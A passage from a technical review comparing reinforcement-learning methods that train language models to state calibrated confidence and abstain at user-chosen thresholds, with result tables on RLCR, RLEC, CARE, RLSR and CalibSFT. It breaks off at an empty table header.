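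Damani and colleagues found the opposite order on HotpotQA. Replacing the Brier term in RLCR with a logarithmic one raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.07 and lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 59.5%. On present evidence, neither rule reliably gives better calibration. The stronger conclusion is that the weights should not be small at the probabilities the model will need to state.

### Results with averaged thresholds

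Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They compared the model's stated confidence under both spreads of thresholds with the output of PPO's critic.

They measured calibration with smoothed ECE, which replaces fixed bins with a gradual average over nearby confidence values. They also report a "signal-to-noise gain", which compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers that users see, averaged over all confidence thresholds, with the same ratio when the model answers everything. An answer with confidence c appears at a share c of the thresholds, so the gain is the logarithm of the confidence ratio, which is average confidence on correct answers divided by average confidence on wrong ones. The last column of the table converts their figures to this confidence ratio.

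| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Confidence on correct ÷ on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 1.1 |
| Correctness reward only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 1.1 |
| Even spread (Brier) | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 2.2 |
| Extreme spread (logarithmic) | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 3.0 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 1.2 |

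Every trained form of confidence was far better than the confidence stated by the model trained on correctness alone, with no loss of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues applied thresholds to the scores, the even-spread and critic versions also came close to the intended behaviour. At nearly every threshold t, the proportion of correct answers was above t among those displayed and below t among those withheld.

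The small model ranked its answers much better than GPT-5 ranked its own, but GPT-5 had received no special training for this task. GPT-5 was also slightly better calibrated than either stated-confidence version and solved far more problems.

The critic had about a third of the calibration error of the even-spread version on BeyondAIME. This may be because the critic learns directly from the squared error of its own prediction, while a model that states its confidence must sample a number and learn from the reward that follows. The advantage was not consistent on AIME, where the problems are closer to the model's level:

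| Confidence | Smoothed ECE, 2024 | AUROC, 2024 | Ratio, 2024 | Smoothed ECE, 2025 | AUROC, 2025 | Ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.223 | 0.877 | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.886 | 1.2 |
| Even spread | 0.032 | 0.955 | 3.2 | 0.077 | 0.951 | 3.0 |
| Extreme spread | 0.075 | 0.894 | 3.7 | 0.084 | 0.900 | 3.9 |
| Critic | 0.070 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 0.042 | 0.938 | 3.0 |

The even spread ranked answers best on both exams, as measured by AUROC, and had a better smoothed ECE than the extreme spread. The extreme spread had the highest ratio of confidence on correct answers to confidence on wrong ones, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the most aggressive reduction of hallucination. But the ratio doesn't measure honesty. Halving every confidence would make calibrated confidences too low without changing the ratio, and stating 0.01 instead of 0.10 for doubtful answers can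 raise it even when 0.10 is accurate.

Wu and colleagues trained the extreme-spread version with GRPO and the others with PPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spread. They switched because GRPO was more stable for that reward, and needing to switch is a practical drawback of the logarithmic rule. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* also compared RLCR with a version of the method that gives extra weight to extreme thresholds. After training on mathematics, that version had 0% coverage at 5% risk on mathematics despite the extra weight, so it gave no answers that a user with that risk limit could accept. On other subjects, its coverage at 5% risk was 11.6%, compared with RLCR's 4.9%.

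Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained model on the factual questions of SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Even spread | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |

Training on mathematics clearly changed how the model stated its confidence about facts, but it remained badly overconfident, averaging roughly 50% confidence on questions it got right 6% of the time. The figures support Wu and colleagues' claim that its calibration error is on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but not their claim that it is on par with Grok 4's. The critic's calibration transferred less well than that of the stated confidence, although the critic ranked the answers slightly better.

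### Confidence in individual steps

A reader can't tell from a single confidence score which step of a long solution to check. Wu and colleagues therefore trained versions of the model that divide the final solution into steps and attach a confidence to each. A user can then set a threshold that highlights doubtful steps instead of hiding the whole response.

The checker marks only the final answer, so the method has to combine the step confidences into one number for the Brier reward to score. Multiplying them makes sense if errors in different steps are independent and the answer is right only when every step is right. But multiplication allows the model to be overconfident at every step. Ten steps at 80% give a product of about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for a wrong solution even though no step looks especially doubtful. If the method takes the minimum instead, at least one step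 must have a confidence of 11% to give the same result, so the reward favours low confidence on the weakest step.

To test the step confidences, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each step was correct. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product of the step confidences and 0.788 with the minimum. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.311 with the product and 0.258 with the minimum. For whole answers, the product was better, with a smoothed ECE of 0.166 against 0.220 for the minimum. The better way to combine confidences therefore depends on whether the user will act on the answer or check the working.

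Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower smoothed ECE for steps, 0.130, but it got 89% of its steps right, so high confidence on every step was close to its actual accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.719, lower than that of both trained versions.

The critic did not help here, despite its strong results for whole answers. It estimates from the text so far whether the final answer will be right. In the examples Wu and colleagues examined, this estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that contained the mistake.

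## Should the threshold be fixed, chosen by the user or computed from the model's answers?

An error penalty fixed before training gives a model one confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5, whether the user is settling a bet or checking a drug dose. A developer who wants a second threshold has to train a second model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty they used.

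Even retraining may have little effect on how often a model abstains. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models using TruthRL with different abstention rewards and found that the share of questions answered barely changed. Abstention changed more in Wei and colleagues' own runs on CRAG, but raising the answer threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 still increased it by only 18 points.

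*TIAR* (2026) replaces TruthRL's constant abstention reward with one computed from each group of rollouts. If a fraction s of the attempted answers is correct, the reward for abstaining is 1 − 2s, which is +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. This strengthens the training signal but does not change the threshold. An attempt earns 2s − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better exactly when s is below one half. To suit users with different tolerances for error, the threshold has to be chosen by the user or calculated from the error rate the user will accept.

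### A threshold in the prompt

The simplest way for a user to choose a threshold is to write it in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but models without special training respond poorly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Their abstention depended on whether the prompt offered that option, and hardly on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

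Without the extra line, a model's decisions were also inconsistent on up to 40% of questions. For example, it would abstain at one threshold and answer at a stricter one, which no fixed belief could justify. Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

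Larger models respond more to the threshold, though not accurately. Moon notes that in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to adjust to the threshold stated in its prompt. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, added Kalai and colleagues' instruction for that threshold to the prompt, and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024 every ten steps up to step 60.

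The model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold it was given. Its errors fell during training at every threshold together, so a strict user got no better ratio of correct to wrong answers than a lenient one. At t = 0, where abstaining has no benefit, the model still abstained, which often left its accuracy below that of a model trained with ordinary RLVR. At t = 1, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attributed the problem to the noise created by training on many thresholds at once, and turned to the stated-confidence rewards described earlier. Mohamadi and colleagues suggested that one model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

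### Why GRPO cancels the threshold

He and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty in any group that doesn't contain all three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstain), and most groups don't. All eight rollouts in a group share one prompt and therefore one threshold. If four are wrong and four abstain, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 at a threshold of 0.1 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9, but the advantage for abstaining is +1 in both cases.

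When He and colleagues reproduced Wu and colleagues' method, groups with a single outcome came to dominate training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem. More three-outcome groups remained on mathematics than on HotpotQA, but even on mathematics the model's abstention rates at different thresholds largely overlapped.

The obvious remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty t/(1 − t) then becomes a problem because it grows without limit as t approaches 1. If thresholds are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average penalty is infinite. A few questions with strict thresholds can then dominate an update to the parameters shared by all thresholds.

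He and colleagues' method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b:

correct: (1 − t)^b

wrong: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

abstain: 0

If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering becomes (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t). The first factor is positive for any t below 1, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when q is above t. The exponent b changes how much each threshold counts in training without changing the best decision at any of them. Setting b = 0 gives the original rewards. At b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no reward or penalty is larger than 1.

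The next table gives the advantage of abstaining in the group with four wrong answers and four abstentions.

| Threshold | Standard GRPO | Mean only, b = 0 | Mean only, b = 0.5 | Mean only, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | +1 | +4.50 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| 0.99 | +1 | +49.50 | +4.95 | +0.50 |

RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The model gets a strong signal about strict thresholds early, when it has to learn that the number in the prompt matters, and gentler updates later.

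### How well RLEC follows the threshold

He and colleagues trained the 4- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with evidence removed. One prompt in ten required an answer, and the rest had thresholds between 0 and 0.9.

On eight test sets, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate of RLEC's 4B model from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% target. The threshold had little effect on models trained with ordinary RLVR, TruthRL or Wu and colleagues' method. Meeting the low targets proves little, since a model that is right on 57% of all questions meets a 10% target without abstaining.

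He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, withholding RLCR's answer whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold t. They used two measures, each averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The first, average overconfidence, is the amount by which accuracy falls short of the threshold. The second is a score of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

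| Model | Method | Accuracy, always answering | Average overconfidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RLVR | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | RLVR | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Learning to follow thresholds barely reduced accuracy. At 4B, RLEC has lower overconfidence and RLCR has the better score, but RLCR's overconfidence of 0.090 is probably an artefact. He et al. count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that abstains on everything at the 0.9 threshold has a shortfall of 0.9 there, which adds exactly 0.090 to an average over ten thresholds. RLCR also has 0.090 on GSM8K, where it is right on 93% of problems. Its stated confidence seems never to have reached 0.9, which would make it underconfident.

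At 30B, RLEC was ahead on both measures. Most of its lead in score came from the two tests of factual knowledge, where it abstained more. RLCR was slightly ahead on the hardest mathematics and on both science tests. He and colleagues found that the two methods had about the same error rate at equal coverage, but RLEC could reach lower coverage, which matters to a user who wants very few errors.

Setting the threshold in the prompt also allows finer control. On two years of AIME problems, He and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01, with 1,024 samples per setting. Abstention rose fairly smoothly with the threshold, even between 0.90 and 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. When the threshold was low, raising it reduced wrong answers much faster than correct ones. RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 0.1, so cut-offs of 0.83 and 0.87 would select the same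 answers.

RLEC did badly on SimpleQA, where the 4B model answered about 5% of the questions correctly. Its average overconfidence was 0.381, hardly better than the RLVR model's 0.389. Its score of −0.107 was better than RLVR's −0.213 but worse than the zero it would have got by never answering. The 30B model also scored below zero. A threshold in the prompt can't help much when the model's confidence doesn't reflect which facts it lacks.

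The ablations support the first part of the diagnosis more strongly than the exact schedule. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped again. The curves also nearly overlapped with b fixed at 1, probably because the threshold still affected the advantages but too weakly. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply.

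A constant b of 0.5 separated them only after about 400 steps, but it finished with slightly lower overconfidence (0.008) and a better score (0.222) than the schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because its accuracy was 0.2 points higher when the model always answered. They ran each setting only once, so that gap is too small to show which is better.

Division by the standard deviation may not explain every earlier failure. Moon notes that Mohamadi and colleagues also found that a single model responded only weakly when told the penalty, and their puzzle experiments used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If they trained this model the same way, the scale of the penalties is a likelier cause.

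### A cut-off computed from a pool of answers

Some users may want to set an error rate, such as one mistake in twenty among the answers they use, without having any view on how confident the model must be in each answer. The threshold that gives a 5% error rate can be lower than 95%. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across its questions. Accepting every answer above 95% gives 2.5% errors. Lowering the threshold to 90% gives 5% errors and doubles the number of accepted answers. The threshold that gives the chosen error rate depends on the whole set of questions.

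In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach compute the threshold from the model's answers and use it to set the reward. Their method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), pools recent answers to several questions and sorts them by stated confidence. For each error tolerance, it finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers stay within that tolerance. An answer on the right side of the threshold earns a reward equal to its distance from the threshold raised to a power, normally 2.

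With a cut-off of 0.5, a correct answer with confidence 0.7 is 0.2 above the cut-off and earns 0.2², or +0.04. A correct answer with confidence 0.3 is 0.2 below it and earns −0.04. The signs are reversed for wrong answers.

The same answer can pass one cut-off and fail another. The table uses the eight confidence values from the earlier gate example, here treated as a pool of answers to different questions. With no errors allowed, the cut-off is 0.90 and two answers pass. With a 25% error rate allowed, the cut-off drops to 0.60 and four answers pass, one of them wrong.

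| Answer | Reward, no errors allowed | Reward, 25% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.95 | +0.0025 | +0.1225 |
| Correct, 0.90 | 0 | +0.0900 |
| Wrong, 0.85 | +0.0025 | −0.0625 |
| Correct, 0.60 | −0.0900 | 0 |
| Wrong, 0.50 | +0.1600 | +0.0100 |
| Wrong, 0.40 | +0.2500 | +0.0400 |
| Correct, 0.30 | −0.3600 | −0.0900 |
| Wrong, 0.20 | +0.4900 | +0.1600 |

CARE averages these rewards over seven tolerances from 0 to 25%. In the mathematics runs, each pool held 384 answers, 32 to each of 12 questions. The pool only sets the cut-offs, and GRPO still compares each rollout with others for the same question. The positive advantages therefore go to rollouts stating higher confidence when the model always gets the question right, and to those stating lower confidence when it always gets the question wrong. Over many questions, the model learns to state higher confidence on easy questions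 than on hard ones.

Two further rewards encourage varied confidence values, because a cut-off can't separate answers with the same confidence. An entropy reward divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and is higher for values in underused bins. A uniqueness reward falls as more answers in the pool have a confidence within 0.01 of the answer's own. CARE adds these rewards to a correctness reward, a format reward and a Brier term, and gives correctness five times the total weight of the coverage terms. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that raising the coverage weight carelessly can teach the model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0.

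### Coverage and accuracy under CARE

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and measured coverage at several error tolerances, averaging the results over three sets of mathematics problems. The classifier is the one from Damani and colleagues' comparison.

| Errors allowed | RLCR | Classifier | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 33.6% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
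| 20% | 57.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| 30% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% at a 5% tolerance is CARE's main result. Its advantage over RLCR gradually disappears as the tolerance rises, and from 10% onward the classifier, which requires running a second model, does about as well as CARE. After training on HotpotQA, CARE reached 74.7% coverage at 5% risk on that dataset, compared with 34.7% for RLCR, and 23.6% on other subjects, compared with 12.3%.

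The gains were less consistent on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model from Google. Coverage at 5% risk rose from 0% to 58.2% on HotpotQA. On mathematics it rose only from 0% to 0.7%, and the improvement appeared at 10% risk instead. After HotpotQA training, coverage at 5% risk on other subjects fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

These figures use the best possible cut-off, chosen by checking which test answers were correct. In practice, a user has to choose the cut-off from earlier labelled questions, and it may work less well on new ones.

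The next table shows results from the mathematics runs with parts of the reward removed one at a time. "Other" refers to five sets of general knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Reward | Coverage at 5%, mathematics | Coverage at 5%, other | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 4.9% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 15.9% | 73.1% | 53.6% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 16.1% | 73.9% | 56.5% |
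| With only the 0% tolerance | 33.1% | 14.4% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Without the coverage terms | 16.3% | 4.6% | 72.4% | 55.7% |
| Without the uniqueness term | 30.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% | 59.7% |
| Without the entropy term | 20.1% | 13.7% | 73.2% | 60.2% |

The coverage terms matter most, and the Brier term hardly matters. CARE matched RLCR's accuracy on mathematics but scored three points lower on other subjects. The diversity rewards may be responsible, because removing either one raised accuracy on those subjects by more than six points. After training on HotpotQA, however, CARE was slightly more accurate than RLCR both on HotpotQA and elsewhere.

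The pool also has to be the right size. At 5% risk on mathematics, a pool of 384 current answers gave 42.4% coverage and one of 2,304 gave 28.7%. The 32 rollouts for a single question gave none, but that pool differed in both size and number of questions, so either could be the cause. Buffers of 5,000 and 10,000 answers also gave none, probably because they included answers from earlier versions of the model.

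Squaring the distance gave 42.4% coverage on mathematics, compared with 36.1% for the plain distance. The plain distance did slightly better on other subjects, at 17.1% against 15.9%.

### Does scoring answers one at a time push confidence to 0 or 1?

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue for CARE on the grounds that rewards such as RLCR's drive confidence to 0 or 1, because they compare each confidence only with its own label, which is always 0 or 1. In theory, this is wrong, because the confidence with the highest expected reward under RLCR is the true probability that the answer is right. This probability is 0 or 1 only if the model can tell for certain which of its answers are right, and in that case the extreme confidence is accurate.

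The criticism applies better to CARE's coverage reward. At a fixed cut-off, the reward rises with confidence if the answer is correct and falls with confidence if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2q − 1 times a quantity that grows with confidence. The confidence that maximises it is therefore 1 when q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5, whatever the tolerance. Adding the Brier term moves the best confidence only part of the way back towards q. With CARE's equal weights on the two terms and a cut-off of 0.5, the best confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is about 0.83.

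The diversity rewards keep confidence from collapsing to the extremes by lowering the reward when values cluster together. Once the values are spread out, the coverage reward is highest when the answers most likely to be right have the highest confidence. This ranks the answers well, but the confidence values aren't probabilities. On mathematics, CARE had a better AUROC than RLCR (0.84 against 0.68) but a worse ECE (0.125 against 0.087), even after Rodriguez and Rohrbach rescaled each method's confidence using labelled training questions. On HotpotQA, the ECEs were 0.080 for CARE and 0.019 for RLCR.

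The measured confidence values don't show polarisation under RLCR either. On mathematics, they were mostly high and given to one decimal place, such as 0.8 and 0.9, and almost never very low. Many answers therefore had the same confidence, and these ties account for at least part of RLCR's low coverage.

The ablation table helps separate this problem from poor ranking. Adding the diversity rewards to a Brier reward, without the coverage terms, gave 16.3% coverage at 5% risk, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. Finer confidence values therefore account for part of CARE's gain on mathematics, but the coverage terms account for more of it. The practical criticism of RLCR is still valid, even though the theoretical explanation for it doesn't hold.

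### Rewarding the ranking alone

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, also use a pool of answers, but without cut-offs. Their method, RLSR, ranks 1,536 answers by stated confidence and gives each a weight that rises steeply towards the top of the ranking. The reward is the weight if the answer is correct and minus the weight if it is wrong. In a pool of eight, the most confident answer has a weight of 2.72 and the least confident 0.125. RLSR therefore penalises every wrong answer, however low its confidence, whereas CARE rewards a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.

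The weights come from the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident, so lower is better. After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on HotpotQA, the AURC was 0.44 with RLSR and 0.51 with RLCR. Of the most confident tenth of answers, 66.0% were right with RLSR and 53.5% with RLCR. However, RLCR was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for RLSR. On mathematics the difference in AURC was smaller, at 0.24 for RLSR and 0.26 for RLCR.

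Rodriguez and Rohrbach got the opposite result when they used RLSR's reward in their own training set-up. On mathematics, RLSR's AURC was worse than RLCR's (0.217 compared with 0.193), and it had no coverage at 5% risk. They suggest that a rank carries less information than a distance from a cut-off. Their version may also have needed different settings, so it is still unclear whether RLSR improves on RLCR.

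Luo and colleagues tested a cut-off chosen in advance on MedQA's medical exam questions. They looked for a cut-off that gave at least 75% accuracy on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. No cut-off reached that target for the RLVR model. RLCR's accuracy fell from 81.0% on the validation questions to 72.2% on the new ones, below the target, while RLSR's was 78.9% on both. But RLCR answered only about 18 of the new questions (1.4%) and RLSR about 38 (3.0%). One more correct answer would have brought RLCR to 78%, so the test barely distinguishes the methods. It does show that a 7-billion-parameter model can safely answer very few questions outside its training subjects.

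*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates answering from estimating confidence. The model answers first and then estimates confidence for that fixed question and answer. Several sampled completions are used to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and the reward favours confidence values that rank in the same order as these estimates. The paper reports better calibration and error detection, with accuracy largely preserved. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's adaptation of ORCE had the best mathematics accuracy of all their methods, 75.0%, but no coverage at 5% risk. However, they dropped the separate confidence stage, so that result is weak evidence about the original method.

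### Matching the threshold to the use

A fixed penalty makes sense when a model is used for one task and the relative harm of an error is known and stable. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for one high penalty scored better than an RLCR-style model with an external threshold. The benefit may come more from learning to answer better than from learning when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with an untrained model whose low-confidence answers they withheld, so that both answered the same share of questions. With a strong confidence measure based on how much sampled answers varied, about 84% of the withheld answers were wrong under both approaches. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from getting more answers right.

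Another approach is to train models for accuracy alone and withhold answers using a probe of their internal activations. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points below TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It also leaves the threshold adjustable, so it is worth trying before a fixed penalty.

When users tolerate different amounts of error, it is safer for the model to produce a confidence score and for ordinary software to apply each user's threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers shown, which isn't guaranteed when the threshold is given in a prompt. This also avoids relying on the model to act on its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that barely abstain more as stated penalties rise, and as a remedy applies the best threshold to their stated confidence afterwards.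 If the threshold represents a penalty per error, the score should be a calibrated probability, which favours RLCR over CARE.

RLEC is more useful when no software can filter the model's answers before the user sees them, or when the user needs finer settings than the round numbers a model gives as its confidence allow. Given the results on SimpleQA, its developers should measure accuracy at each threshold, on the kinds of questions the model is meant to answer, before offering the setting.

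CARE suits an operator who has a stream of similar questions, a limit on the overall error rate, and people to handle the questions the model doesn't answer. The operator needs a labelled sample from that stream to set the threshold, and a new sample when the questions change. Moon found that a threshold on a different score, the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, also depended on the questions. A threshold of 0.75, tuned on one set of trivia questions, did worse on another set than giving the model the option to abstain.

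## Why can confidence stay miscalibrated even when calibration is rewarded?

A proper scoring rule determines which confidence earns the most reward, but training may never reach that confidence, as in the Qwen3 14B runs with an RLCR-style reward. This is partly because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates, and partly because a model tends to write only a few different confidence numbers before training.

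### Division by the standard deviation

The earlier example of rollouts stating 0.6 and 0.9 showed how GRPO's division by the standard deviation can favour overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured the effect with a toy model in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They made 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, picked a random "yes" rate between 0 and 1 for each category, and sampled each answer at its category's rate. The model only chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category, and its reward was the logarithmic score.

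They then trained Qwen3 4B on data from real biology experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. RLOO, in the table, is similar to GRPO, but it subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | ECE, toy | AUROC, toy | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
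|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

With the division, the toy model's confidence ended up at 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and at 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. Rates above 0.5 average about 0.75, so 0.99 is about 0.24 too high on average, which accounts for the ECE in the table. Accuracy was the same under all four algorithms because a yes-or-no decision depends only on whether the confidence is above or below 0.5.

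A short approximation shows why this happens. Suppose the true rate is p and the rollouts state numbers clustered around m, with a small standard deviation s. All of them face the same outcome. Under the Brier score, if the outcome is "yes", a slightly higher number gains reward at a rate of 2(1 − m), and the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 2(1 − m)s. If it is "no", a higher number loses reward at a rate of 2m, and the standard deviation is 2ms. The average push towards higher numbers is therefore

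without the division: 2p(1 − m) − 2(1 − p)m = 2(p − m)

with the division: p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s

The first expression is zero when m equals p, so training settles on the true rate. The second doesn't contain m, so if p is 0.6, it is positive whether the model states 0.6 or 0.95, and confidence keeps rising. The logarithmic score gives the same result. In effect, the division turns a proper scoring rule back into the naive reward of c for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one.

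Bereket and Leskovec explain the same effect by comparing the standard deviations of the rewards for "yes" and "no" outcomes. When a model leans towards "yes", the rewards vary more if the outcome is "no", so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the penalties that should lower its confidence. They trained only with the logarithmic score, but found the same pattern when they calculated the advantages for the Brier score.

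The gene experiment probably overstates the harm somewhat. Bereket and Leskovec compared all four algorithms at the training step that suited the other three, but GRPO's score on validation questions had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO sooner would have given a better-calibrated model.

The effect is also weaker when a model's own answers are graded, because rollouts for one maths problem can differ in correctness. Right and wrong answers in a mixed group share one standard deviation, so dividing by it can't shrink the penalties more than the bonuses. The problem returns in uniform groups, where every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. For a question the model solves 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts are entirely correct and almost none are entirely wrong, so the uniform groups push confidence up.

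DAPO discards such groups, but this creates a smaller bias of its own. Only about 82% of the answers in the remaining groups are right, so a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to state a confidence of about 0.82 instead of 0.90.

The usual argument for keeping the division is that it stabilizes training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) write that it makes training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards and gives a low-variance signal, but they don't compare runs with and without it. Experiments by He and colleagues with thresholds in the prompt offer some indirect support, since abstention swung sharply when they removed the division and left the error penalties unbounded. The Brier penalty avoids most of that danger because it never exceeds 1. Damani and colleagues trained without the division, as did Pavlenko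 and colleagues, and Bereket and Leskovec removed it without losing accuracy. Leaving it out looks like the better default for a confidence reward with bounded penalties.

### A narrow range of starting numbers

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a confidence below 0.5, and confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as confidence in correct ones.

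Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the average push on a number's logit, the raw score that determines its probability, is

probability of writing the number × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.60 in the other 1%. Under the Brier score, 0.60 earns about 0.12 more than the average, but because the model rarely writes it, the expected push towards it is only 0.0012. The push would be about 25 times as strong if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. The signal is also intermittent, because only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a 0.60.

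A model can lower its ECE without learning to state low confidence. If it is right 75% of the time, it only has to state 0.75 on every answer instead of 0.95. Discrimination improves only if wrong answers get lower numbers than correct ones, and the model rarely samples low numbers.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with three different confidence rewards. Each time, ECE fell during training, from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

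The test results are better than those training curves. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, averaged over eight sets of maths problems. The curves may look worse because Wang and colleagues trained RLCR only on groups with both right and wrong answers. This leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, where confidence is easiest to rank.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30, which keeps the average target at 0.60.

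About 61% of the raw confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore kept 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learns the confidence number from every example but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

They then ran five confidence methods with and without this stage. DCPO and CoCA reward the answer and the confidence separately. C3RL uses a whole number from 0 to 9 for confidence. The table gives averages over the eight maths sets.

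| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with CalibSFT | ECE | ECE with CalibSFT | AUROC | AUROC with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
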